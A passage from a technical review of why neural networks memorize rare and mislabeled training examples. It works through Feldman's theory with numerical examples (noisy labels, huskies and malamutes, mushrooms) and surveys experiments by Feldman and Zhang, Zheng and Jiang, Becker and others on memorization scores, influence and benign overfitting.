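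The conclusion holds under much heavier noise. If random draws replace 90% of the labels, a recorded label is right with probability 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19, and each alternative has probability 0.09. Fitting 1,000 singletons now gives 190 right answers and 810 wrong ones, which is still better than guessing. The most accurate learner possible fits more than four wrong labels for every right one, because each recorded label is still more likely to be right than any single alternative.

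*Label Noise* (2024) describes a related property called immunity. Under this kind of noise, a learner that comes as close as possible to the best error rate on noisy labels also does so on clean ones, so it can ignore the noise. This holds because uniform replacement shrinks every label's probability by the same factor and then adds the same constant, so the likeliest label stays the likeliest. Immunity does not mean that the learner should fit every training label, because its error is measured on new examples with fresh random errors, and copying an old error does not help to predict a new one. For a singleton, ignoring the noise and fitting the training label are the same policy only because the learner has a single label to go on.

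Feldman states that the margin of a singleton is at least $\kappa$ in this noise model. This holds when the rest of the data provide no evidence about the label, but often they provide some. With 10% replacement, a recorded label of "bird" is 91 times as probable if the animal is a bird as if it belongs to any other given class. A learner that already favored "mammal" over "bird" by more than 91 to 1, because the hedgehog resembles other mammals, should reject the label. With 90% replacement, odds of a little over 2 to 1 would be enough.

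### What fitting a wrong label gains

Feldman writes that "even labels of outliers and noisy labels need to be memorized", which is easy to misread as a claim that the errors do some good. The ten-class example shows where the gain comes from. Suppose that a learner refuses one singleton's label and guesses. If the label was right, the learner goes from always right on that kind to right one time in ten, and loses 0.9 of the kind's frequency. If the label was wrong, it gains 0.1. With 10% replacement the average loss is

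$$0.91\times 0.9-0.09\times 0.1=0.81,$$

in units of $\tau_1$, and Theorem 2.4 gives the same figure (a margin of 0.90 times a 0.9 chance of not guessing the recorded label). The right labels produce all of the benefit of fitting, and the wrong ones reduce it slightly. A learner fits the wrong labels because, with the information it has, any policy that refuses them refuses right ones too.

This is consistent with *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022), although the two seem to conflict. The paper reports that fitting the correctly labeled part of a dataset improves accuracy on new, clean data, while fitting the wrongly labeled part reduces it. It uses "memorization" only for fitting wrong labels, a narrower sense than Feldman's. Separating the two effects requires knowing which labels are wrong. A learner without that knowledge can only choose how much to fit overall, or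 use some clue to decide what to fit. The paper describes the task as finding the sweet spot between fitting nothing and fitting everything. For singletons under random noise, the best choice according to Theorem 2.4 is to fit everything.

Whether fitting a label is necessary therefore depends on the information available. A second opinion on the hedgehog would change the probabilities, and with them the margin and the theorem's recommendation.

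### Huskies and malamutes

Real annotators make systematic errors, confusing classes that look alike and often in one direction. Suppose 100 singletons are unusual photographs of sled dogs, each too different from the others to help a model classify them. Eighty show malamutes and 20 show huskies. The annotators label every husky correctly but call 60% of the malamutes huskies, perhaps because some of them have never heard of malamutes.

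The label "husky" then appears on the 20 real huskies and on 48 malamutes, so it is wrong about 71% of the time. The label "malamute" appears 32 times and is always right. A learner that fits all 100 labels classifies 52 dogs correctly, while one given the error pattern predicts "malamute" every time and classifies 80 correctly.

Theorem 2.4 correctly assigns no penalty for failing to fit a "husky" label here, because a picture with that label is more likely to show a malamute, so the label's margin is zero. The "malamute" labels still have the largest possible margin, and failing to fit them would add the full $\tau_1$ each to the expected error. Whether fitting "husky" helps depends on how common the two breeds are as well as on the annotators' error rate. Because malamutes outnumber huskies four to one, it helps only if the annotators mislabel fewer than a quarter of the malamutes. If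 the breeds were equally common, it would help at any error rate below 100%.

The learner cannot infer the error pattern from these labels alone. Careful annotators would also produce 68 husky labels and 32 malamute labels for a group with 68 real huskies and 32 real malamutes. In that case, fitting every label gets all 100 right, while answering "malamute" every time gets 32 right. Because the data are identical whether the annotators were careful or made errors, no method can do best in both cases without an assumption about the annotators.

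Statisticians know this problem well. *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise*, which studies classifiers that take a vote among the most similar training examples, notes that unknown error rates cannot be estimated without further assumptions. One of its assumptions is that most labels are correct. Taken literally, that holds for the sled dogs, since 52 of the 100 labels are right, but the label "husky" is usually wrong. A learner needs to know how reliable each particular label is.

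Outside information can help. If the collection also contained several hundred ordinary photographs of malamutes with known pedigrees, the share labeled "husky" would give the error rate. According to *Label Noise*, when errors depend only on the true class, some algorithms still approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow. Applying the error rate from ordinary photographs to singletons also requires assuming that annotators err as often on strange pictures as on ordinary ones, and they probably err more often on the strange ones.

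### Wrong labels with many correct neighbors

Now suppose that the collection contains 200 sparrows, and that one of them has the label "fish". The other 199 labels say "bird". With 10% random replacement, each "bird" counts for "bird" over "fish" by a factor of 91 and the single "fish" counts the other way by the same factor, so the odds that sparrows are birds are overwhelming. Two sparrows labeled "bird" against one labeled "fish" would already leave odds of 91 to 1. (If there were only two sparrows and their labels disagreed, a learner could do no better than to pick one of the labels.)

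Having many examples of a subpopulation helps even when most of their labels are wrong. With 90% replacement, about 38 of the 200 sparrows would have the label "bird" and about 18 would have each of the other nine labels. A learner could still infer that sparrows are birds, and fitting the 162 wrong labels wouldn't help it. The reason for fitting a singleton's wrong label therefore disappears once there are enough other examples from its subpopulation to identify the right one. Feldman likewise says that memorizing a mislabeled example from a subpopulation with many other examples is unnecessary and can be harmful.

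The harm from fitting the wrong label depends on how many other pictures the model mislabels as a result. About 0.4% of new pictures in this collection are sparrows. If the model also labels as fish the 5% of sparrows most like that photograph, its error rises by 0.02 percentage points, as much as it would from guessing on about 26 singletons in the Zipf example. If the model makes an exception only for that photograph, its error does not rise.

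The theory can explain only part of why networks fit wrong labels. In the Zipf example with 10% replacement, about 4,500 of the 50,000 labels are wrong, but only about 770 of those are on singletons. The other 3,700 or so are in subpopulations with at least two examples, where Theorem 2.4 gives no reason to fit them. A network with perfect training accuracy fits all 4,500, whereas the best algorithm would leave most of them unfitted. Feldman notes that with noise, a perfect fit may no longer be optimal, even though memorizing some wrong labels still is.

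His answer is that errors are not spread evenly. He says annotators of most benchmark datasets mislabel only relatively atypical examples, which would put a larger share of the wrong labels on singletons. That may be true of ordinary benchmarks, but it can't explain why networks fitted all the labels that Zhang and colleagues corrupted at random in CIFAR-10. Random corruption is as likely to hit a typical picture as a rare one, so something other than accuracy on rare kinds must account for that fit.

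### How noisy are the singletons?

Feldman supports fitting noisy labels by observing that standard benchmarks have little noise and that it mainly affects hard examples. Low noise favors fitting, but if errors are concentrated on hard examples, singletons have more than their share of them, which weakens the case. Suppose that 5% of all labels in the Zipf example are wrong, all on singletons. Since 17% of the examples are singletons, 29% of singleton labels would be wrong.

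Fitting would still be the best policy. With 71% of the labels right, the margin is 0.68 if the errors scatter evenly over nine alternatives and 0.42 if one alternative accounts for all of them. But the overall error rate makes fitting look safer than it is. If each kind has a single plausible alternative, fitting stops helping when half of the singleton labels are wrong, and errors in 8.5% of the whole dataset could be enough for that. Similarly, if the sled dogs made up 1% of a dataset, their wrong labels would add only half a percentage point to its overall error rate.

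Theorem 2.4 also assumes that annotators' errors don't depend on how common a kind is. If annotators mostly mislabel blurred pictures of things that will never appear again, the labels on the kinds that matter are more reliable than average, and fitting helps more than the theorem suggests. Fitting helps less if the errors are concentrated on the kinds that matter. In the two-frequency example from earlier, about 27% of singletons belong to kinds common enough to matter. If annotators mislabeled exactly those and got every outlier right, 73% of singleton labels would be correct, but fitting them would be practically useless. That extreme is hard to imagine because annotators would have to do best on the very rarest kinds, but they could easily show a milder version of the pattern, in which they are unsure about uncommon species but have no trouble with odd pictures of familiar ones.

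### Scoring probabilities

The analysis so far has used 0–1 loss, which counts each prediction as right or wrong and ignores the model's confidence. Most classifiers are trained to minimize log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Log loss is therefore very high for a confident mistake. The table applies both measures to new examples from the singleton subpopulations, with ten classes and random replacement as before. It assumes that the model treats each subpopulation like its one training example.

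| Model's answer | 10% replaced: mistakes | 10% replaced: log loss | 90% replaced: mistakes | 90% replaced: log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for all classes | 90% | 2.30 | 90% | 2.30 |
| 99.9% on the recorded label | 9% | 0.82 | 81% | 7.38 |
| The label's actual reliability (91% or 19%) | 9% | 0.50 | 81% | 2.27 |

With 10% replacement, a near-certain answer is much better than a guess on both mistakes and log loss. With 90% replacement, it makes fewer mistakes than guessing but has more than three times the log loss. The best answer under log loss moves toward the recorded label only as far as the label's reliability justifies, which at 19% is very little. The learner would still memorize the label in the sense that its answer would change without it. But the case for fitting a label completely, so that the model is as sure of the hedgehog as of a sparrow, depends on counting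 mistakes and ignoring confidence.

### Declining to answer

Theorem 2.4 compares algorithms that must answer every time. Suppose instead that a model may decline, with a loss of $c$ for declining, 1 for a mistake and 0 for a right answer. The best rule is to answer only when the chance of being wrong is less than $c$. Suppose there are 1,000 singletons with 10% replacement, and the model is tested on one new example from each kind. Fitting every label gives a loss of 90. Declining on all of them gives a loss of 50 if $c$ is 0.05 and 200 if $c$ is 0.2, so a learner should decline in the first case and fit in the second. With 90% replacement, fitting gives a loss of 810 and is better only if $c$ is above 0.81, when declining is nearly as bad as a mistake.

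A learner that declines to answer on every singleton avoids the 90 mistakes but gives up 910 right answers, and it still has not separated the hedgehog from the kiwi.

Separating wrong labels from correct ones among rare examples is much more useful when the learner can decline to answer. If it must always answer, a perfect detector of wrong labels reduces the number of mistakes from 90 to about 80, because the learner still has to guess on the labels it rejects. If it can decline for a penalty of 0.05, it can answer on the 910 good labels and decline on the 90 bad ones, for a total penalty of 4.5, compared with 50 for the best policy without a detector.

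### Mistakes that differ in cost

The theorem also counts every mistake equally. Suppose a program sorts photographs of mushrooms into edible and poisonous, the label on a singleton is right 91% of the time, and calling a poisonous mushroom edible is 20 times as bad as calling an edible one poisonous. If the recorded label is "edible", repeating it has an expected loss of 0.09 × 20 = 1.8, and answering "poisonous" has an expected loss of 0.91, so the learner should reject the label even though it is probably right. If the recorded label is "poisonous", the learner should repeat it, because the expected loss is 0.09 for repeating it and 18.2 for rejecting it.

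The same reliability therefore justifies fitting one class of label and rejecting the other. A learner should fit a label when the odds that it is correct exceed the ratio of the harm from fitting a wrong label to the harm from rejecting a correct one. For the "edible" labels here, the odds are about 10 to 1 and the ratio is 20, so the learner should reject them, even though it will lose some rare, correct knowledge about edible mushrooms.

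The seriousness of an error can depend on the species as well as on the direction of the error. If mistakes on one deadly mushroom species matter 100 times as much as mistakes on others, its frequency is effectively multiplied by 100. A species that would otherwise be rare enough to be an outlier may then be well worth memorizing from one photograph, provided that its label is reliable enough.

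## Experiments on whether memorized examples improve accuracy

Feldman's theory makes two testable predictions. First, training a network without its memorized examples should reduce its accuracy more than leaving out the same number of ordinary ones. Second, a memorized photograph of a kiwi, for example, should help the network classify a particular kiwi photograph in the test set, and usually no other training image should be able to replace it. Feldman and Zhang tested both predictions in 2020 on ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits.

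### Scoring every example with the same models

Estimating one example's memorization score to within about 0.1 takes on the order of 100 training runs without that example. Scoring 50,000 pictures one at a time would therefore take about five million runs. Feldman and Zhang let each model miss many examples at once:

1. Draw a random subset containing 70% of the training examples, train a model on it, and repeat this thousands of times.
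2. For each training example, find the share of models that output its given label among those that saw the example, and subtract the same share among those that did not.
3. For each pair of a training example and a test example, make the same comparison using accuracy on the test example. The result is the influence of the one on the other.

If $h_k$ is the model trained on subset $I_k$, the estimated memorization score is

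$$\widetilde{\mathrm{mem}}(i)=\Pr_k[h_k(x_i)=y_i\mid i\in I_k]-\Pr_k[h_k(x_i)=y_i\mid i\notin I_k].$$

Every training run contributes to every score, so the number of runs needed does not grow with the size of the dataset. Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, about 2,800 models were trained with any given picture and 1,200 without it, which keeps the standard error of a score below 0.02. On ImageNet, the standard error stays below 0.025.

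This still takes a lot of computation. Training one ImageNet model took 100 passes over the data, each lasting about half an hour on eight graphics processors, so 2,000 models needed roughly 100,000 hours on an eight-processor machine. To reduce the computation, they used a standard network, ResNet-50, with settings short of the state of the art even then. Trained on all the data, it reached about 73% test accuracy on ImageNet and 76% on CIFAR-100.

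The shortcut also changes what the score measures. Suppose the training set has two nearly identical kiwi pictures, and a network recognizes kiwis if it has seen either one. By the original definition neither is memorized, because removing one leaves the other. With random 70% subsets, a model trained without one picture is also trained without the other 30% of the time, so each picture scores about 0.3. With three such pictures, each scores 0.09. An estimate above 0.25 therefore suggests that the training set contains at most one other example like it, which is a slightly looser condition than being a singleton.

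### Removing the memorized examples

On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images (about 410,000) had memorization scores of 0.3 or more. Training without them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points when a random 32% were removed. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images scored above 0.25. Memorization played a much smaller role on MNIST, which has thousands of examples of each digit and little variation among them.

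Feldman and Zhang suggest that memorized images improve accuracy more than randomly chosen ones because most randomly chosen images are easy and add nothing. Their results support this only in part. A random 32% of the images includes about 32% of the memorized ones, so if easy images added nothing and the loss were proportional to the number of memorized images removed, the random removal would have lowered accuracy by about 1.1 points. It lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, so easy images evidently matter when hundreds of thousands of them are removed together, even if none matters alone.

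The loss per removed image is also modest, at about $0.11/n$, where $n$ is the number of training images, compared with $0.47/n$ for each singleton that a model gets wrong in the Zipf example. The comparison is rough because many of the removed images are not singletons and the network still classifies some similar images correctly without them. But the Zipf example probably overstates how much memorizing a typical high-scoring ImageNet image improves accuracy.

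The removal test cannot settle whether fitting wrong labels helps, because it removes atypical, ambiguous and mislabeled images together. Suppose that the 410,000 images included 370,000 rare but correctly labeled ones that raised accuracy by 4 points, and 40,000 mislabeled ones that lowered it by 0.6 points. Removing them all would lower accuracy by 3.4 points. The drop would be the same if the mislabeled images had no effect and the rare ones raised accuracy by 3.4 points. *APEX* (2026) argues more generally that researchers obscure what memorization means when they conflate valid atypical examples with noise. It describes uncertainty about a valid atypical example as reducible and uncertainty from noise as irreducible.

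The theory claims that a learner that cannot tell wrong labels from rare correct ones does best by fitting both. Testing this would require comparing the network with the best learner that sees the same data but rejects some labels. Removal experiments instead compare the network with a learner trained without the removed pictures.

Removing a correctly labeled example can lower accuracy even when memorizing its label was unnecessary. For instance, a network might use a kiwi photograph to improve its general features for feathers and foliage without ever fitting the label "bird". The removal test therefore shows that high-scoring examples carry information that the rest of the data lacks, but not that a network must fit them.

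### Test images that depend on one training image

The second prediction is more specific, so the evidence for it is more informative. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of a training image and a test image with the same label, in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 0.15. They chose 0.15 after running the search on CIFAR-100 twice, with 2,000 models each time. The two searches found 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of each set also appeared in the other. The searches agreed less at lower thresholds.

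| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images affected | Share of test set | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

On both larger datasets, nearly nine in ten of the affected test images depended on a single training image. One would expect this if the training set held only one example of each of these kinds of image. If a test image had three equally good lookalikes in the training set, each would have an influence of only about 0.09 and none would be listed.

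Feldman and Zhang then trained 100 networks on CIFAR-100 with the training images in these pairs and 100 without them. Removing the images lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 affected test images it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. Accuracy on the other 9,112 test images hardly changed. The conference version of the paper gives the number of training images removed as 964, or 2% of the training set, and reports that removing 11,000 random images, or 22%, lowered accuracy by about as much. Nearly all of the benefit from the 964 images was on a small number of similar test images, whereas a general improvement in the network's features would have raised accuracy across the whole test set.

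The 2.5-point loss is inflated because the 964 images made the list by matching at least one of these particular 10,000 test images. A kind of picture that makes up one new image in 50,000 has an expected 0.2 examples in a test set of that size, so most such kinds have no test image. On a fresh test set, many of the 964 would match nothing and removing them would lower accuracy by less, while other memorized images that showed no effect here would matter. The share of test images affected does not depend on which training images happened to have a match, so it is the better estimate of how often a new picture depends on one memorized example.

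That share is only 2.92% on ImageNet. Each of the 1,641 pairs has an influence of at least 0.15, and more than 80% of the influences that Feldman and Zhang found were below 0.4, so together the pairs account for between 0.5 and 1.7 points of test accuracy. Removing all the high-scoring images lowers accuracy by 3.4 points. The rest of that loss must come from influences too weak for the search to detect, or from effects that appear only when many images are removed together. Weak influences would fit the theory, since a memorized kiwi may help only slightly with a kiwi seen from another angle, but the experiment does not confirm them.

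### Near-duplicates and uncounted harm

Feldman and Zhang consider the image pairs the most compelling evidence. To avoid choosing flattering cases, they sorted the training images in the pairs by influence and printed examples at regular intervals. Most pairs show an obvious resemblance. However, influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or from photographs taken in one session. Such pairs result from how people assembled the datasets, and CIFAR-100 contains many of them. Memorization therefore helps most with the test images that users of the network would be least likely to submit.

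More than four-fifths of the pairs have influences below 0.4, and the images in these pairs look similar but usually do not come from the same set of photographs. This objection weakens the theory but does not refute it, although the examples in which memorization helps most are also the least natural.

The search has another limitation, which bears directly on wrong labels. It counts only positive influences between images with the same label. The hedgehog labeled "bird" would lower accuracy on test hedgehogs labeled "mammal", which is a negative influence between two classes, so the search excludes it on both grounds. The influence values that other researchers can download from the project's page, *ImageNet Pre-computed Memorization and Influence Value Estimates*, also cover only pairs within a class, because the full table would exceed 250 gigabytes. Whoever wants to know how much harm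 the memorized errors do will not find it in these pairs. (Influence on other examples might also help to identify wrong labels, a use that depends on having other examples to check against.)

### Other networks, and the last layer

To test whether memorization depends on the network, Feldman and Zhang repeated the estimates on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, Inception and DenseNet. The sets of memorized examples and of influential pairs overlapped heavily with those from ResNet-50, and they differed more when the networks' accuracy differed more. This suggests that what a network memorizes depends mostly on the data, at least among image networks of this generation with similar accuracy.

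They also tried an estimator that needs less compute. A classification network computes a list of numbers for each image, called its representation, and the last layer turns that list into a label. They trained one ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100, kept its representations fixed, and retrained only the last layer on 4,000 random subsets. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 training images with memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 under full retraining. It also found 457 influential pairs, but the images in most of them did not look alike.

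The network that produced the fixed representations had already trained on every image, so the representation of an odd-looking sunflower was close to those of the other sunflowers before the last layer was trained. Leaving its label out of the last step therefore changed nothing. The count of 38 is low because memorization had already happened in the earlier layers, and an estimator has to retrain those layers to detect it.

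Becker and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result with a different method. They used random labels and attached an extra output layer after each of the 12 blocks of an ImageNet network. The layer after the first block could recover almost none of the random labels, and accuracy rose with depth. The deeper representations were more abstract but still specific enough to distinguish individual pictures.

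### Three language tasks

In 2022, Zheng and Jiang repeated the removal test on text with DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. They used 6,920 film-review sentences labeled positive or negative, 10,000 sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence implies the other, and 10,000 Yahoo! questions with answers, sorted into ten topics.

They computed their score with an influence function instead of training thousands of models. The function uses the slope and curvature of the training loss to estimate how the probability of an example's label would change if that example counted slightly less in training. The derivation assumes that the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum, which isn't true of neural networks. To check the method, they removed the top-ranked examples from a set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and this again lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. They also trained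 three models on the reviews from different random seeds, and the models ranked the examples almost identically, with correlations of 0.98 or higher. This agreement shows that the ranking is stable, but not that it is correct.

Removing the 30% of reviews with the highest memorization scores lowered accuracy by about 1.44 percentage points, against 0.70 for a random 30%. On the test set of 1,821 sentences, that is about 26 and 13 fewer correct answers, averaged over five retrainings. On the other two tasks, removing memorized examples also consistently lowered accuracy more than removing random ones.

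The accuracy loss on film reviews is less than half of what Feldman and Zhang measured on ImageNet for a similar share of the data. One likely reason is that pretraining makes many rare labels predictable. Another is that there are only two possible answers, so a model that guesses still gets half right.

It is less clear for sentences than for photographs that high-scoring examples come from rare subpopulations. The most memorized sentence pairs do often depend on matching words that rarely occur together in the training data. For example, "keyboard" and "piano" occur together only twice, and "iPod" and "mp3 player" only once. However, the high-scoring film reviews stand out mainly because they mix praise with criticism, which makes them harder to classify but is not rare.

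Zheng and Jiang also traced each score to individual words. The model had to memorize mainly the words that pointed to the wrong answer, such as praise in a negative review. This is consistent with the network learning a rule and then storing exceptions to it. They did not look for pairs of training and test sentences, so their study supports the first prediction but leaves the second untested for language.

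### What researchers have added since

Few people have repeated either experiment. When Li and colleagues discussed the theory in their 2025 survey of the field, the only empirical support they cited was the two studies above. Much of the later work uses the published scores without recomputing them, so it relies on one network's estimates on two datasets. Nobody appears to have published the complete procedure for a network of the size now in commercial use, and an obvious reason is that it requires thousands of training runs.

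Researchers who apply the score to new material usually use a smaller version of the estimator. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 models on random 80% subsets of their digit-addition task and scored the examples containing the digit 9, which they had made rare on purpose. They measured the difference in loss instead of accuracy. The ten most memorized examples each appeared exactly once in the training set. This shows that a smaller version of the estimator can pick out rare examples that an experimenter has planted, but not how many rare examples natural data contain. The individual scores are also noisy, because each example was left out of the training data for only about 20 models.

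*Anatomy of a failure* (2026), a study of image networks in scientific fields, estimates memorization only for the hardest 5% of training samples. It presumes that the other 95% are not memorized or differ little between fields. On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, about a third of the training images had memorization scores above 0.25 or 0.3. If scientific images are similar, a 5% cutoff misses most of the memorized examples.

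The most substantial recent criticism comes from Becker and colleagues, who question whether the score measures memorization at all. For each CIFAR-100 training image, they measured how often the extra output layer recovered its random label, averaged over 50 training runs. Independent estimates of this measure correlated with each other at about 0.9, but its correlation with the published memorization scores was only 0.08. They argue that the published score measures generalization, because it depends on whether the network can predict an image's label from the other images. They point out that two similar images unlike anything else in the dataset would not get high scores even if the network had memorized both.

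They are right about what the score measures, but the theory needs that quantity because it concerns labels that the rest of the data fail to predict. The objection about similar images also applies less to the estimates than to the definition, because with random 70% subsets two near-identical images would score about 0.3 each. It applies in full to groups of three or more.

The criticism applies more strongly to the removal test. A high score marks an example whose label cannot be predicted from the rest of the data, so it is not very surprising that such examples contribute more to accuracy than random ones. If nearly all the high-scoring examples were errors or outliers, they would be expected to contribute less. The removal test rules that out, and the influential pairs add to this evidence by showing which test examples benefit.

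Becker and colleagues also ran something closer to the missing experiment, keeping the data but making it harder for the network to memorize. They penalized the network for retaining individual details, which helped on ImageNet but hurt on CIFAR-100. The difference in network design does not explain these opposite results, since a vision transformer, the type they had used on ImageNet, also lost accuracy on CIFAR-100. Near-duplicates explain part of the loss, because the penalty reduced accuracy less on a version of CIFAR-100 in which other researchers had replaced the duplicated test images.

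Two of their further tests support the theory. When they trained on smaller portions of ImageNet, the networks memorized more, but the penalty stopped helping, so reducing memorization was no advantage when data were scarce. They also trained on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet designed to have few training images in some classes. With the penalty, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images, while some larger classes improved and others did not. Overall accuracy on full ImageNet can therefore rise while the network fails to learn the rarest classes.

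The evidence on language is thinner. On the Yahoo! questions, the penalty reduced memorization in RoBERTa, a larger pretrained model, but did not improve test accuracy. This result is equally consistent with memorization being useful there and with it making no difference.

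## When fitting a wrong label is necessary, harmless or harmful

The removal experiments can't show how fitting one wrong label affects a model's other predictions. In Feldman's basic model, the damage stays inside one subpopulation, so fitting the hedgehog labeled "bird" causes errors only on hedgehogs. Real networks have no such boundaries, and work outside his model reaches very different conclusions about how far the damage spreads, mostly because of different assumptions about the data.

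### Fitting noisy numbers almost exactly

*Memorize to Generalize* (Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi, 2022) describes a linear regression problem in which the best predictor must fit its training data far more closely than the noise would seem to justify. Each of the $n$ examples has $d$ numerical features. The correct answer is a weighted sum of those features, and the recorded answer is the correct one plus a random error with variance $\sigma^2$. Because $d$ is larger than $n$, some set of weights always reproduces every recorded answer exactly. Training error is the average squared difference from the recorded answers, and prediction error is the average squared difference from the correct answer on a new input.

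A single measurement explains most of the result. Suppose that a correct value has variance 1 and that the measurement adds an error with variance 0.01. The best guess is the measured value divided by 1.01, or about 99% of it. The expected squared difference between the guess and the measurement is then

$$\frac{\sigma^4}{1+\sigma^2}\approx 0.0001,$$

a hundredth of the variance of the measurement error. Someone who kept further away from the measurement, on the grounds that it is noisy, would lose accuracy.

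Classical statistics does not reach this conclusion because it usually assumes many measurements of the same quantity. Their average differs from each of them by about the measurement error, so a good fit leaves a training error close to $\sigma^2$. When there are more features than examples, each example mostly provides evidence about a direction that no other example covers, much like a singleton. Cheng and colleagues prove that for small $\sigma^2$ the best predictor has a training error of about

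$$\frac{\sigma^4}{\sigma^2+1-n/d}.$$

The table shows their model's results for a very large dataset with twice as many features as examples, correct answers with variance 1, and $\sigma^2=0.01$. All three rows use ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, and differ only in the strength of the penalty.

| Penalty | Training error | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact fit) | 0 | 0.5100 |
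| Best possible | 0.0002 | 0.5096 |
| Strong enough to leave a training error equal to the noise variance | 0.0100 | 0.521 |

No method can avoid the first 0.5 of the error, since half of the directions have no data. On the remaining error, the model that stops at the noise variance does about twice as badly as the best model, while the exact fit is only 4% worse than the best. So the best predictor here nearly interpolates, although exact interpolation is never the best.

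They also prove that beyond a certain training error, the excess prediction error grows at least in proportion to the training error. That proportion is only about 0.0004 in this example, so the theorem guarantees a much smaller gap than the 0.011 between the last two rows. Fitting closely also helps only if the noise is low. If the noise had as much variance as the correct answers, the best training error would be about 0.56 of the noise variance, and near-exact fitting would be a mistake.

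### From numbers to class labels

In this regression problem, every recorded answer is slightly off. Label noise in classification usually leaves most labels right and a few entirely wrong, and a learner that has to name one class can't fit the label "bird" 99% of the way.

Rare, large errors can produce the same variance. If one recorded answer in 10,000 is off by 10 in either direction, the noise variance is 0.01. The theorem still applies to linear methods. They would reproduce most of a recorded 10, even though correct values with variance 1 almost never reach 10. A method that discounts implausible answers would do better, but it would be nonlinear. Cheng and colleagues extend their result to nonlinear methods only when the errors follow a normal distribution, which practically rules out such large errors.

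That remedy doesn't help with classes either, because a wrong label is no more extreme than a right one. For example, "bird" is an ordinary label for a small brown animal, even when it is wrong. Feldman's Theorem 2.4, which uses the probability that a label is correct, is therefore still the main argument that a learner must fit some wrong class labels. Cheng and colleagues describe two-class linear classification as an open problem, because their proof depends on squared error and the natural solution for classes is not linear in the labels.

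### Noise in features that do not recur

The exact fit in the table is an example of benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy data perfectly and still predicts almost as well as possible. According to Cheng and colleagues, Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler (2020) gave conditions under which the exact fit with the smallest weights reaches the optimal error in linear regression. The conditions concern the data's effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which the minor variation is spread.

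Suppose a model has a few strong features that determine the answer and $p$ weak ones that are random for each example, like specks on a photograph. If the strong features leave an error $r$ on one training example, the model can fit that error by placing small weights on the example's specks. A new input has different specks, so these weights change its prediction by only about $r/\sqrt{p}$, which is a thousandth of $r$ with a million weak features. If $n$ examples each have an error with variance $\sigma^2$, fitting them all adds variance of about $n\sigma^2/p$ to a new prediction, or 5% of $\sigma^2$ for 50,000 examples and the same million features. This approximation fails when $p$ is close to $n$, and the damage is then much larger.

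Feldman replies that results of this kind show a learner can tolerate interpolation, not that it needs to interpolate. The calculation above supports him, because a learner that did not fit the wrong labels would avoid even the 5%.

Storing the hedgehog's wrong label in specks would keep it from harming predictions for later hedgehogs. But nothing in the training data would make a network store the kiwi's correct label differently, and storing that label in specks would keep it from helping with later kiwis.

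*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) uses a small regression task to show that the harm from fitting noisy labels depends on the size of the random features in each input. The correct answer follows a smooth curve in one feature, and the recorded answers are noisy. The models trained until the training loss fell below $10^{-6}$. When the random features had a standard deviation of $10^{-4}$, the model followed the curve, with a sharp spike at each training point. At $10^{-3}$, it relied so heavily on the random features that it learned the curve only in part. Without random features, it had to bend the curve through every noisy point, and it predicted poorly between them. The $10^{-4}$ result makes memorization look slightly more harmless than it is, because the test inputs had no random features, and the stored noise could have affected predictions only through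 those features.

### Networks that learn a rule despite wrong answers

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained small two-layer networks on a task whose correct rule they knew. The networks had to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Half of the 12,769 possible pairs served as training data, and in the most extreme setting Liu and Lu replaced the answers to 80% of these with random wrong ones. They trained the networks for 200,000 passes over this data.

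With that much noise, networks that fitted the training answers did badly on new pairs, but their weights contained most of the rule. When such a network learns the task, each hidden neuron's weights form a wave across the 113 numbers, because remainders wrap around like the hours on a clock. Liu and Lu split each neuron's weights into waves of different frequencies and kept only the strongest. The filtered network was nearly perfect on new pairs, although about 5,100 of its 6,400 training answers had been wrong. The deleted part reproduced many of the wrong answers and contributed little on new pairs.

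This is less surprising given how many neighbors each pair has. About 56 training pairs share each remainder. At 80% noise, about 11 of those have the right answer, while each particular wrong answer appears less than once on average. Once a network has learned to group pairs by remainder, the right answer is by far the most common in each group, as it is for the mislabeled sparrow among 200 sparrows. Every wrong answer in this task has many correct neighbors, and the data contains no rare but correct exceptions. In data that does contain them, a filter that keeps only the general rule would delete a correct exception, such as the memorized kiwi, along with the errors.

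The filter also requires knowing in advance what the rule looks like. Liu and Lu tried a more general method that ranks neurons by their largest possible effect on the output and removes the weak ones. It improved accuracy much less, even though they used correctly labeled validation data to decide how many neurons to keep. The rule and the stored errors were spread over the same neurons.

Once a network was large enough to fit every answer, making it wider generally did not reduce its accuracy on new pairs and often raised it. Networks near the minimum size needed to fit every answer were less accurate, presumably because they had to use the same limited capacity for both the rule and the errors. With two of the activation functions they tried, accuracy levelled off as width increased.

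### Hidden layers that are more accurate than the output

Something similar happens in image networks. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) trained seven combinations of network and dataset, with datasets including CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. For each combination, they replaced the labels of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the training images with random ones, and trained until the network fitted at least 99% of the labels or had made 500 passes over the data.

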